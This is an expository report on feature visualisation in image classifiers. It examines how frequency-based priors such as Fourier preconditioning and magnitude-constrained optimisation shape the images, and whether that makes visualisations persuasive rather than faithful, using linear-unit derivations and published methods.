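# Whether natural-image frequency priors make feature visualisations persuasive rather than accurate

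## Feature visualisation and the frequency statistics of photographs

Feature visualisation is a method for studying artificial neural networks that process images. A computer generates a picture that makes one chosen part of the network respond strongly, and a person looks at the picture to work out what that part responds to. Without guidance, this tends to produce speckle, so most researchers steer the process. Many push the picture's mix of coarse and fine detail towards that of photographs. Any technique that does this is a spectral prior. The steered pictures are much easier to read, but researchers disagree about whether they are also more accurate about the network.

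### Units and activation maximisation

A vision network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. In an image classifier, the last layer gives one score per category, such as "pineapple" or "white shark". To explain part of a network, a researcher first picks a unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe the usual choices in *Feature Visualization*, using GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. A neuron is a single number at one position in a layer. A channel is the set of numbers that one detector produces across the image. A logit is a category's score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. A unit may also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. One GoogLeNet neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars, and such cases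 are a reason to doubt that single neurons are always the right thing to explain.

Activation maximisation is the search for the input that makes a unit respond most. Write $a(x)$ for the unit's activation when the network receives the image $x$. The search is for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\, a(x)$$

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, credit the idea to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009 and give the standard procedure. The network's weights, which training has already set, stay frozen. For every pixel, the computer works out how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. Starting from random noise, the computer then nudges all the pixels at once in the direction of the gradient, and repeats:

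$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Training a network relies on the same calculation, except that there the images stay fixed and the weights move. Gradient ascent finds a local peak, and nothing guarantees that it is the highest one, so the image depends on the starting noise, the step size and the moment at which the researcher stops. Zhu and Cangelosi stop after 1,000 steps; Olah and colleagues ran 2,560.

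Small changes in the objective also matter. If a researcher maximises the probability of "ladybug" rather than its logit, the probability can rise either because the ladybug score rises or because every other score falls. The search can therefore succeed with an image that contains little of what raises the ladybug score, which is why most visualisations of a category use the logit.

A researcher could instead look for the photographs that excite the unit most, but these also contain things that merely accompany whatever the unit responds to. If it responds to the pattern on a football, those photographs will also be full of grass, and a viewer can't tell from them which of the two matters. The argument for synthesis is that an image built from the gradient should contain only what drives the unit. However, the search usually returns one extreme example. Olah and colleagues show a GoogLeNet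 channel whose visualisation has eyes and downward curves, and looks like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that excited the channel broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The original picture was readable and excited the channel, but a viewer who saw only that picture would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

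### What the search produces without a prior

Without added constraints, the formula above produces an image full of noise and fine repetitive patterns, which Olah and colleagues call "a kind of neural network optical illusion". The neuron responds strongly to this image, but a human viewer can recognise almost nothing in it. Carefully tuning the step size does not help. A very long run brings out some of what the neuron detects in ordinary images, but the fine patterns still dominate.

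These images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Gradient ascent on the pixels can produce both. Researchers only partly understand why the fine patterns arise, and one of the main disputes is whether they are an artefact of the search or a real property of the unit.

Nearly every method therefore adds some pressure towards more natural images. "More natural" is vague, but the spectral version of it can be stated in numbers, which requires describing an image by its frequencies instead of its pixels.

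### Magnitude and phase

The two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves. MathWorks' *Creating natural textures with power law noise* (2023) describes its output as a set of instructions for laying flat waves on top of one another until they recreate the image. For a greyscale image $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high, the brightness at column $c$ and row $r$ is

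$$I(c,r) = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{u,v} M(u,v)\,\cos\!\left(2\pi\left(\frac{uc}{W}+\frac{vr}{H}\right)+\varphi(u,v)\right)$$

Each pair $(u,v)$ identifies one wave, with $u$ cycles across the width of the picture and $v$ cycles down its height. Waves with few cycles make up broad gradations of light, and waves with many cycles make up fine detail. The magnitude $M(u,v)$ is the wave's strength, and the phase $\varphi(u,v)$ is its shift, which determines where the bright crests fall. Together, the magnitudes and phases determine every pixel, and both can be computed from the pixels. Sliding the whole picture sideways changes only the phases and leaves all the magnitudes the same.

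### The one-over-frequency spectrum

Photographs of very different scenes have similar magnitudes. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six black-and-white photographs of scenes in England and Greece with no buildings, roads or other artificial objects. He digitised them at 256 by 256 pixels, corrected for the blur of the camera and film, and averaged the magnitudes over all orientations. In each photograph, the magnitude fell roughly in proportion to one over the frequency $f$. A wave with 100 cycles per picture therefore had about a tenth of the magnitude of a wave with 10 cycles. Power, which is magnitude squared, fell as $1/f^2$. White noise, the usual starting point for activation maximisation, has a flat spectrum by definition.

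There is a reason to expect this particular slope. When a viewer steps back from a surface, its details shrink and move to higher frequencies. Scenes come at all distances, so an average over many of them should have about the same contrast at every scale. An octave is the band from one frequency to its double, and if power falls as $k/f^2$ the energy in an octave is

$$\int_{f}^{2f}\frac{k}{s^{2}}\,2\pi s\,ds = 2\pi k\ln 2$$

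which does not depend on $f$. Fine waves are individually weak, but there are many more of them, and the two effects cancel. Field's six photographs did show roughly equal energy per octave, with a good deal of variation from one to the next.

The rule describes an average and has exceptions. Field's sample of six photographs was small, and he allowed that it might be biased. He also named scenes that break the pattern, such as a field of grass or the night sky. Simoncelli (2005) adds that scale invariance has to fail near the size of a single pixel and near the size of the whole picture. If a unit responds to dense fine texture such as grass, the images that excite it most may well have a different spectrum from the average photograph, and a prior that favours the average spectrum will steer the visualisation away from them.

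The rule also explains the speckle more precisely. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, whereas a network's gradient often has large components at high frequencies, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out. Each step of the ascent adds some of that fine detail to an image that began as noise, so the result has far more magnitude at high frequencies than a photograph does.

### Where the recognisable content sits

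If photographs have much the same magnitudes, most of what distinguishes them must be in the phases. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, showed this by combining the phases of one picture with the magnitudes of another, and vice versa. Each hybrid looked like the picture that supplied its phases.

Removing either the phases or the magnitudes altogether leads to the same conclusion. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) had already reported that keeping the magnitudes and setting every phase to zero produces a small bright patch on a dark background, with no resemblance to the original. Keeping the phases and giving every wave equal magnitude produces something like a sharpened and rather noisy copy. Under certain mathematical conditions, mainly that the picture has a known finite extent, the phases determine the whole picture except for its overall brightness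 scale. Oppenheim and Lim recovered a 128-by-128 image from its phases, and after 50 rounds of their procedure they could not tell it from the original by eye.

A sharp edge needs waves of many different frequencies to line up at the same place, as Wichmann and colleagues note in their work on human vision. The phases determine where each wave's crests fall, and therefore whether the waves line up, while the magnitudes set only how strong each wave is.

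In their 1981 paper, Oppenheim and Lim also combined a picture's own phases with magnitudes averaged over five other, largely unrelated pictures. The result was easy to recognise and looked somewhat more natural than the version with equal magnitudes. The added naturalness came from the other five pictures and carried no information about the scene shown. This did no harm in their experiment because the phases were already correct, but in feature visualisation there is no correct set of phases to start from.

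Phase does not always carry a signal's content. Oppenheim and Lim give the example of a steady vowel sound, whose identity depends on a few strong resonances. Those resonances are in the magnitudes, so a version that keeps only the phases loses them. They suggest that phase is enough when the magnitudes vary smoothly with frequency, as they do in most photographs. A strictly regular pattern, like the vowel, concentrates its energy in a few frequencies, so a phase-only version would probably lose its content too. Some units seem to respond to such patterns. In the middle layers of MobileNet, a small image classifier, Zhu and Cangelosi found channels whose visualisations were honeycombs, grids and checkerboards. The magnitudes may be a large part of what those units respond to.

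Magnitudes may also help a viewer recognise the general type of a scene. Researchers have claimed that people can categorise scenes from magnitudes alone, without information about where anything is, but the evidence is mixed. Loschky and Larson (2008), in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, tested one possible explanation for the mixed evidence, that magnitudes could help people tell a natural scene from a man-made one but not a highway from a street.

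### A natural spectrum with random phases

The reverse experiment keeps natural magnitudes and discards the phases. If every wave has a magnitude of one over its frequency and a random phase, the waves add up to a soft, blotchy texture. MathWorks presents this recipe as a way to make artificial clouds and terrain. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan describe a version that starts from particular photographs. A statistical model fitted to a photograph records how strongly pixels vary together at each separation, which amounts to recording the magnitudes. A new image drawn from the model with random phases keeps the photograph's balance of coarse and fine detail but has no objects, because nothing makes the waves line up into edges.

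An image can match the frequency spectrum of photographs perfectly and still depict nothing, so a natural spectrum is poor evidence that a visualisation is informative. For the same reason, a prior that acts only on magnitudes cannot by itself produce a recognisable object, such as a shark. The object depends on the phases, which in activation maximisation come from the network's gradient, though the prior influences which phases the search settles on. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) relies on this separation, holding the magnitudes at a natural-image average and optimising only the phases.

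Defenders of spectral priors, including Fel and colleagues, hold that controlling the image's frequencies removes artefacts of the optimisation and leaves an image that still depends only on the network under study. Critics argue, along the lines of Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, that researchers have kept adjusting the method until people find the images intelligible, partly by removing patterns to which the units do respond. They conclude that the prior makes the image look like an explanation whether or not it is one.

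## How a spectral prior shapes the image

Activation maximisation can apply a spectral prior as a penalty, a preconditioner or a magnitude constraint. A penalty lowers the score of images with a lot of fine detail. A preconditioner does not change the scores, but it makes coarse detail appear first during the search. A magnitude constraint limits the search to images with the required Fourier magnitudes.

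The easiest unit on which to compare them is a linear one, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Call the weights $g$, and let their Fourier transform $\hat g(u,v)$ have magnitude $|\hat g|$ and phase $\theta$. For an image with magnitudes $M$ and phases $\varphi$, the activation is

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{u,v}|\hat g(u,v)|\,M(u,v)\,\cos\big(\varphi(u,v)-\theta(u,v)\big)$$

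Each wave in the image contributes separately to the linear unit's response, and its contribution is large if the unit is sensitive to that frequency and the wave's crests line up with the weights. The gradient equals the weights, $g$, whatever the image. Without a prior, gradient ascent from a plain grey image (which counts as zero) therefore draws a copy of the weights, and no other image with the same total energy excites the unit as much. This makes the linear unit a useful test, because we know the correct image and can attribute any departure from it to the prior. No unit deep inside a vision network is this simple. The linear-unit calculations that follow are original to this report.

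### Penalties on high frequencies

With a penalty, the optimiser maximises the activation minus an amount that grows with the fine detail in the image. *Feature Visualization* describes two versions. The explicit version subtracts a multiple of the total difference between neighbouring pixels. The implicit version takes an ordinary gradient step, blurs the whole image slightly, and repeats. Blurring shrinks fine waves more than coarse ones, so it amounts to penalising each wave's squared magnitude, more heavily at higher frequencies.

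Suppose the penalty on a wave of frequency $f$ is proportional to $f^2M^2$, which is roughly what squared differences between neighbouring pixels give. The search then maximises

$$a(x)-\frac{\lambda}{2WH}\sum_{u,v} f^2M^2$$

and for the linear unit the best image has the right phases and the magnitudes $|\hat g|/(\lambda f^2)$. Relative to the unit's own sensitivity, a wave with one cycle across the picture comes out 4,096 times stronger than a wave with 64 cycles. Running the search for longer doesn't help, because the penalty has moved the optimum itself. Nor does a gentler penalty, since for a linear unit $\lambda$ sets only the overall contrast and leaves the balance of coarse and fine detail as it was.

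Blurring the image after each gradient step has nearly the same effect. If each blur keeps a fraction $b(f)$ of the amplitude at frequency $f$, the amplitude settles at $\eta\,\hat g\,b/(1-b)$, where the blur removes exactly what the gradient adds. For a light Gaussian blur, the factor $b/(1-b)$ also falls off as $1/f^2$, and then faster at the highest frequencies.

Penalising high frequencies weakens edges along with the speckle, because edges need high frequencies too. Some researchers replaced the blur with a bilateral filter, which smooths within regions but preserves strong edges. Olah and colleagues considered this a slight improvement.

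### The Fourier parametrisation

Other researchers blurred the gradient and left the image alone. The two procedures look similar, but they have different consequences. Detail already in the image never fades, so a fine pattern can still build up if the gradient keeps asking for it. Olah and colleagues recognised this as preconditioning, a standard technique in optimisation in which the search climbs the same hill using different coordinates. They then chose the coordinates deliberately. As Fel and colleagues write it, the image is

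$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}(z\odot w)$$

Here $z$ holds one complex number per frequency, which stores a magnitude and a phase. The weights $w$ are fixed and shrink as frequency rises, $\odot$ multiplies $w$ and $z$ frequency by frequency, and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ adds up the resulting waves into a picture.

1. Fill $z$ with small random numbers.
2. Multiply by $w$ and apply the inverse transform.
3. Convert the result into ordinary colours and squeeze each pixel into the permitted range.
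4. Shift, scale and rotate the image by small random amounts.
5. Run the network, work out how the activation changes with each number in $z$, and move $z$ accordingly.
6. Return to step 2.

Olah and colleagues wanted coordinates in which natural images are "whitened", meaning that every frequency carries equal energy on average. Magnitudes in photographs fall as one over frequency, so the weights $w=1/f$ achieve this, with a finite value set separately for frequency zero, the picture's average brightness. Lucent, a PyTorch version of their software, optimises in Fourier coordinates by default and sets the power of the decay to 1. The search then starts from a soft cloud texture instead of speckle, because multiplying white noise in $z$ by $1/f$ produces a natural spectrum with random phases.

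No image is out of reach, because $w$ is never zero. The first step is nevertheless heavily biased. For the linear unit, the slope with respect to $z$ is $w\hat g$, apart from a constant. A step from zero therefore sets $z=\eta w\hat g$, and converting back to an image multiplies by $w$ again:

$$\hat x=w\cdot\eta w\hat g=\eta\,w^2\hat g$$

With $w=1/f$, frequency 1 gains a factor of 4,096 over frequency 64, the same ratio that the $f^2$ penalty produced at its optimum. For this unit, a researcher who stops after one preconditioned step has therefore imposed the penalty without adding it to the objective.

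A similar prior applies to colour. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training images and used a Cholesky decomposition, which factors the covariance matrix $C$ into $LL^{\mathsf T}$, to define three new colour coordinates that vary independently. A step in those coordinates multiplies the colour gradient by $LL^{\mathsf T} = C$. If all three channels had equal variance and a correlation of 0.9 with one another, the first step would favour changes in brightness over changes in hue by a factor of 28. A unit that responds to differences between red and green would start at a disadvantage, just as a unit that responds most to fine stripes does.

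The weights shape the image, and the Fourier transform alone has very little effect. With plain gradient steps, setting $w=1$ in the equation above gives $\hat x=\eta\hat g$, which is the ordinary pixel step with a different step size, so the transform cannot suppress high-frequency artefacts by itself. Zhu and Cangelosi claim that it inherently does, but the algorithm they print has no $w$ and computes the image as $\mathcal F^{-1}(z)$. If their images do contain less fine detail than a pixel search would produce, something else in the procedure must be the cause, and the random shifts, scalings and rotations that they also apply are a likely candidate.

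The optimiser also matters. Olah and colleagues used Adam, which divides each coordinate's slope by a running estimate of that slope's typical size, so that steep and shallow directions move at similar speeds. On a linear unit the slopes never change, and Adam moves the real and imaginary parts of every $z$ by the same amount at every step. This cancels one factor of $w$, so frequency 1 gains a factor of 64 over frequency 64 instead of 4,096. It also cancels $|\hat g|$, so the image acquires magnitudes close to $1/f$ whatever the unit's sensitivities are, and it keeps only a rough version of the unit's phases. Early in a run, a preconditioner with Adam therefore behaves much like a magnitude constraint.

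### When more steps undo the bias

A preconditioner should be harmless if the search runs to the end and there is only one end to reach. A linear unit needs some limit on the image for this to make sense, or the contrast grows forever. Suppose the limit is a charge of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ on total energy that treats all frequencies alike. The objective is now concave, meaning that it has a single peak and no other place to get stuck, and the peak is at $g/\lambda$, a faithful copy of the weights. Plain gradient ascent with $w=1/f$, and a step size that brings the one-cycle wave to its final value at once, gives after $t$ steps

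$$\hat x_t=\frac{\hat g}{\lambda}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{f^2}\right)^{t}\right]$$

The bracket is the fraction of a wave's final strength that it has reached. The table includes the run lengths used by Zhu and Cangelosi (1,000 steps) and by Olah and colleagues (2,560 steps). The last row is for the finest wave that a 224-pixel picture can hold along one side.

| Cycles across the picture | 1 step | 1,000 steps | 2,560 steps | 25,600 steps |
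|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 0.4% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 0.02% | 22% | 46% | 99.8% |
| 112 | 0.01% | 8% | 18% | 87% |

The bias eventually disappears, but slowly, because doubling the highest frequency that has appeared in the image takes four times as many steps. A much larger step size would make the coarsest waves overshoot and diverge. These percentages show how a method that excludes no frequencies can still leave most of the fine detail out of the image when the researcher stops it. They do not describe any published image, because Adam moves fine waves faster than plain ascent does.

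*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the preconditioner only speeds up the search or also changes the image it would eventually converge to. The paper's images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, so the search had not converged. With all other regularisers turned off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. Stopping the search early would explain both observations, even if the preconditioner had no effect on the image at convergence.

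The prior can also change where the search ends when the objective has several peaks. Suppose a unit responds to whichever is stronger in the image, stripes with 2 cycles or stripes with 40. The stripes' positions are fixed, except that light and dark can swap without changing the response. If both patterns have equal weight and the energy penalty is the same as before, the coarse and fine stripes give equally high peaks. The search ends at whichever pattern is stronger in the starting noise, because the gradient strengthens only that one. If the search starts from white noise in the pixels, it ends at each pattern half the time. If it starts from white noise in $z$ with $w=1/f$, the coarse stripes are typically 20 times stronger at the start, and the search ends at them in about 97% of runs. More steps never recover the fine stripes in those runs, because the search has already reached a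 peak. The percentage barely changes even if the unit responds 10% more strongly to the fine stripes, which makes them the true maximum.

A researcher who ran that search a dozen times would probably see coarse stripes every time and wrongly conclude that the unit responds only to them. Each picture would be accurate, because coarse stripes do excite the unit, but incomplete, because the prior would have determined which of the patterns that excite the unit appeared.

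### Why Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes

Fel and colleagues objected that the Fourier parametrisation let through too much fine detail. It had worked on older convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, but they report that on larger modern networks it produced uninterpretable images however many augmentations they added.

Fel and colleagues made ten visualisations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories using a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the image into patches and relates all the patches to one another. They produced each image by maximising the category's logit with the Fourier parametrisation. They then compared the average Fourier magnitudes of these images with the average over all ImageNet training photographs. The visualisations had much more energy at high frequencies. The same comparison showed no such excess for LeNet or VGG, two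 older convolutional networks.

They tentatively suggest that the low-frequency boost from $w$ stops working when a network is too deep, so high frequencies eventually come through. This fits how a preconditioner works, since it slows the growth of fine detail but does not prevent it if the gradient favours that detail persistently enough. But the comparison measures only the finished images, so it cannot separate the effect of depth from other differences between a ViT and a VGG. It also does not show whether the excess high frequencies are an error of the search or something the ViT responds to.

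Their remedy, which they named MACO (for magnitude-constrained optimisation), takes the magnitudes out of the search altogether:

$$x=\mathcal F^{-1}\!\left(r\,e^{i\varphi}\right),\qquad r(u,v)=\text{average magnitude at }(u,v)\text{ over ImageNet}$$

The expression $re^{i\varphi}$ is a complex number with magnitude $r$ and phase $\varphi$. The steps are these.

1. Compute $r$ once from the photographs, and keep it for every unit and every network.
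2. Give every frequency a random phase.
3. Build the image from $r$ and the current phases.
4. Cut out a random crop, covering 25% of the image on average, enlarge it, and add a little random noise.
5. Run the network on the crop, work out how the activation changes with each phase, and adjust the phases.
6. Return to step 3, for 256 steps in all.

This halves the number of quantities to optimise and removes the need to tune $\lambda$ or $w$. The image has a natural spectrum from the first step, whatever the network. Fel and colleagues describe the result as free of explicit regularisation. That is true in the sense that nothing is subtracted from the score, but a constraint is the strongest of the three priors, because no amount of pressure from the unit can override it. (Learned image generators, which confine the search to realistic pictures, are stronger still.)

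MACO also keeps a running total of how strongly each pixel's brightness affected the activation during the run. Fel and colleagues use this total as a transparency mask to fade out regions that had little effect. Multiplying a picture by a mask changes its frequencies, so the picture that viewers see no longer has exactly the magnitudes $r$.

### Two detectors that receive the same image

For the linear unit, the effect of fixing the magnitudes follows from the first equation of this section. With $M=r$, each term is $|\hat g|\,r\cos(\varphi-\theta)$, and it is largest when $\varphi=\theta$. The best image is therefore

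$$\hat x=r\,e^{i\theta}$$

The unit's phases survive intact and its magnitudes have vanished. In their place are the magnitudes of the average photograph.

Two units might both detect a bright spot in the middle of a 256-pixel picture. The weights of each form a Gaussian bump, with a standard deviation of 2 pixels for one and 20 pixels for the other. If positions are measured from the centre of the picture, the transform of each bump is also a Gaussian, which is positive everywhere, so every phase is zero and the transforms differ only in magnitude. At 10 cycles per picture, the narrow detector's sensitivity is 89% of its value at frequency zero, while the wide detector's is about six millionths of its value there.

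Under the magnitude constraint, both units have the same optimal image. With $r=1/f$, it is a bright point surrounded by a halo whose brightness is inversely proportional to the distance from the centre. A viewer would correctly learn that each unit responds to something bright in the middle, but could not tell a detector of small dots from a detector of broad glows. With no prior and only the total energy fixed, the two images would be the two bumps, one ten times as wide as the other.

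The same holds for any two linear units where one's weights are a Gaussian-blurred copy of the other's. The image shows the position and polarity of the preferred pattern, but not its scale or sharpness. Polarity is preserved because a detector of dark spots has every phase shifted by half a cycle relative to a detector of bright spots, so its image is a dark point.

The constraint distorts the image more for a unit that responds only to regular stripes. Suppose the unit's weights are a single wave with 40 cycles across a 512-pixel picture. The constraint forces every other wave into the image at its natural strength, and because the unit doesn't respond to those waves, they keep their random starting phases. The stripes make up about one part in 30,000 of the picture's contrast energy, so a viewer would see clouds. The unit responds about 175 times more weakly than it would to pure stripes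 with the same energy. A preconditioner starting from a grey image produces pure stripes, because $w^2$ can only rescale frequencies that are already in $\hat g$. This difference could matter for the MobileNet channels whose visualisations show honeycombs and checkerboards.

The result for the two spots is weaker when the optimisation run is short. The slope for each phase is proportional to $r|\hat g|\sin(\varphi-\theta)$, so phases change very slowly at frequencies to which the unit is barely sensitive. If the search used plain gradient steps and stopped early, the wide-spot detector would get a smooth glow overlaid with random fine texture, and the narrow-spot detector would get a clean point. The unit's magnitudes would then affect which phases had settled and which had not. Fel and colleagues used NAdam, which, like Adam, speeds up movement in directions where the slope is shallow, and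 this removes much of that difference.

### Augmentations as a hidden spectral prior

Researchers usually present random shifts and rotations as a demand for robustness. The image should still excite the unit after a small disturbance, and patterns that work only at one exact alignment should drop out. On a linear unit, random shifts do something more specific. If $p(s)$ is the probability of a shift $s$, the average activation is

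$$\mathbb E_s\big[a(x\text{ shifted by }s)\big]=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{u,v}\hat g^{*}\,\hat x\;\hat p$$

where the star reverses the sign of the phase and $\hat p$ is the Fourier transform of the shift probabilities (with the sign convention that suits the direction of the shift). The search behaves as if the unit's weights had been blurred by the spread of the shifts. A moderate shift hardly moves a broad wave relative to its own length, but it moves a fine wave by several whole cycles, so that light and dark cancel in the average. In other words, random shifting is a low-pass filter, which lets coarse waves through and blocks fine ones.

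The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. If we assume the two shifts have 17 and 9 equally likely positions along one side of a 224-pixel picture, then under the shifts alone a wave with 1 cycle across the picture keeps 99% of its influence on the average activation, a wave with 10 cycles keeps 22%, and a wave with 64 cycles keeps 0.5%. Rotation and scaling weaken this influence further, especially towards the edges, since a 5-degree turn moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels.

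A researcher could therefore optimise raw pixels, with no frequency weights and no penalty, and still be using a spectral prior. Unlike the preconditioner's bias, this prior's effect does not fade with more optimisation steps, because averaging over transformations changes the objective. It also complicates comparisons between methods. Fel and colleagues used ten transformations with the Fourier parametrisation and two with MACO, so the images differ in more than how each method treats magnitudes.

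MACO's crops also filter the image's frequencies. In the Xplique software library's implementation, documented in *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, the default is 32 crops per step from a 512-pixel image, with the crop size falling steadily from 50% of the image to 5%. If those percentages refer to the side, the last crops are about 26 pixels wide. Enlarged to the 224 pixels that many classifiers take as input, such a crop can contain almost nothing finer than 13 cycles across, although the input has room for 112. By the end of the run, any preference the network has for fine detail at its input therefore has little effect. A wave with 40 cycles across the whole image has only 2 in such a crop, so the network receives it as coarse detail. The fine detail in a finished MACO image may therefore reflect which coarse patterns the network responds to most strongly.

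Under a magnitude constraint, random shifts can affect only the phases, because the magnitudes cannot fall. If the shifts follow a bell curve, $\hat p$ is positive and the image that most activates a linear unit does not change. If they are uniform, $\hat p$ is negative in some frequency bands (about 13 to 26 cycles per image for 17 shift positions in a 224-pixel image), and light and dark swap places in those bands. Zero-mean noise does not change a linear unit's average activation, with or without the constraint, so any effect it has in MACO must come from nonlinearity.

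Nonlinear units can also be unaffected by the low-pass filter. Jitter shifts the image without changing the magnitudes of its frequency components, so a unit that measures the strength of the 64-cycle wave, wherever its crests fall, responds the same way after every shift. Jitter suppresses fine detail only when the detail's position affects the unit's response, and the loss for a given channel depends on how much the channel's response varies when the pattern moves.

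### What changes in a deep network

The exact identity between the two spot detectors does not carry over to deep networks. It would still hold if an increasing function were applied to a linear unit's output, because the same image would score highest. But a deep unit combines the outputs of many filters, each passed through its own threshold, so the waves no longer contribute separately, and the strength of one can decide whether the network responds to another. Two deep units that differ only in the scale they prefer would then usually lead to different phases, and so to different MACO images. Crops also allow the images to differ, because the constraint fixes only the magnitudes of the whole picture. A small region can have a quite different spectrum as long as the rest compensates, so the image can contain a patch of clear stripes even though it cannot be a uniform field of them.

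Limiting pixel values also breaks the identity, because an image that had exactly the magnitudes $r$ before the limit is applied does not have them afterwards. Lucent passes every pixel through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps values between 0 and 1. The sigmoid flattens the tops of a strong smooth wave, which adds weaker waves at multiples of its frequency.

Pixel limits alone can also hide a unit's magnitudes. If the only rule is that each pixel must lie between black and white, the best image for a linear unit is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative. Both spot detectors have positive weights everywhere, so both produce a completely white image, which is less informative than MACO's bright point. MACO's constraint on magnitudes is therefore not the only one that can obscure scale. Any rule about which images are allowed determines which of a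 unit's properties the best image can show.

In a network of any depth, MACO gives every image in its search the same frequency magnitudes before cropping and squeezing, whether the unit detects fur or grass. If the two units prefer different amounts of fine detail across the whole image, the visualisations can show that difference only through the arrangement of the waves.

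## Natural-looking, faithful and persuasive: three different properties

People who call a visualisation natural usually mean more than that its frequency spectrum matches a photograph's. Even an image that is natural in every sense may misrepresent what the unit responds to.

### Three levels of naturalness

Naturalness is how closely an image resembles photographs by some stated measure. The least demanding measure compares the image's Fourier magnitudes with their average over many photographs. MACO images and artificial clouds both match this average by construction.

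A more demanding measure compares what a trained network computes from the images. The researcher passes a set of visualisations and a set of photographs through the network and records the activations at one layer. The usual summary is the Fréchet Inception distance, or FID:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the mean and covariance of the activations for the visualisations, and $\mu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ are those for the photographs. A lower FID means a closer match, and zero means that the means and covariances are equal. FID depends on the network that supplies the activations, so whether a set of images counts as natural can change with the network.

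Human judgement of naturalness is a separate measure. Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, compared people's judgements with the prediction errors of 25 image and video generators. Each pair of test images had the same content, but in one image the arrangement of a face or the lighting of a scene was wrong, while low-level image statistics changed little. The differences in the generators' errors correlated with people's judgements, at up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes. Some of this agreement remained after Fukiage controlled for distances between network features and for standard image-quality scores. People's sense of what looks natural therefore depends partly on things that neither a spectrum nor a feature distance fully captures.

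### Four tests of faithfulness

A visualisation is faithful if it accurately conveys what the unit responds to. High activation doesn't establish this, because speckle can excite a unit more than any recognisable picture does. Four tests are more specific:

1. The visualisation predicts responses to new inputs. People who have seen it can say which of two new images will excite the unit more, and they are right more often than people who haven't.
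2. It shows what causes the response. Adding the pattern to other images raises the unit's activation, and removing it lowers the activation.
3. The network processes it as it processes photographs. The visualisation and the photographs that excite the unit produce similar activations in the earlier layers, which path similarity measures.
4. It differs when units differ. Two units that respond to different things have different visualisations.

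An image can pass some of these tests and fail others. Under a magnitude constraint, a narrow spot detector and a wide one both give the same bright point, which excites both detectors but doesn't show how they differ. The GoogLeNet picture of a dog's head also excited its channel, but a viewer who relied on it would not have expected the channel to respond to a spoon.

Persuasiveness is how strongly a visualisation convinces viewers that they understand the unit, whether or not they do. To measure it, an experimenter has to record viewers' confidence as well as their accuracy. Suppose a prior raises average confidence from 50% to 80%, while correct predictions rise from 55% to 60%. The prior has made the images slightly more faithful and much more persuasive. Persuasiveness is harmless when accuracy rises with it, because an accurate picture ought to convince people.

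### Omission and addition

A prior can make a visualisation leave out something the unit responds to, or add something it doesn't respond to. Blurring removes edges even when the unit detects edges, and a magnitude constraint can surround a stripe detector's stripes with clouds. To show that something was left out, a researcher has to find an image that the prior discourages and that excites the unit more than the visualisation does. Showing that something was added only requires erasing it and finding that the activation doesn't fall.

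*Feature Visualization* places methods on a scale from no regularisation to searching through real photographs. Weakly regularised images avoid misleading correlations but have less connection with how the network behaves in use. Strongly regularised images are more realistic but more likely to include things that merely accompany whatever the unit responds to. The risk of adding irrelevant features therefore grows along the scale. The risk of leaving out relevant ones follows the scale less closely, because a penalty on fine detail is near the weak end but still weakens the edges in every image.

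### The case against spectral priors

Critics of spectral priors point to the speckle that the search finds without one. They argue that if the question is what excites the unit most, the speckle is the answer, and the prior replaces it with a different one. Defenders reply that they want to know how the network behaves on real images, where they say such patterns don't occur. That reply depends on whether photographs contain these patterns, which is still disputed.

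The next premise, that the image's readability comes from the prior and not from the unit, is only partly true for a spectral prior. MACO gives every unit the same magnitudes, so if the image for "white shark" looks like a shark and the image for "pineapple" looks like a pineapple, the difference must come from the network's gradient, apart from chance differences in the starting phases. In such cases the prior makes visible what speckle would otherwise have hidden. It can still influence which of the unit's preferences appears, as it did for the unit that responded equally to coarse and fine stripes.

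Critics also point out that researchers kept these priors because the pictures looked better. Defenders can answer that nobody tuned the one-over-frequency slope to make units look meaningful, since Field measured it in photographs long before anyone used it for visualisation. But researchers chose whether and how strictly to impose it, and which augmentations to add, and they made many of those choices guided by how the pictures looked.

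Finally, critics hold that viewers assume a readable picture is accurate. Only experiments with people can settle whether they do.

If all these premises hold, a visualisation's readability is not evidence that it is accurate. A readable visualisation could still be accurate, though, so critics who want to show that spectral priors mislead need direct evidence that the priors remove or add content.

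### Choosing methods by eye

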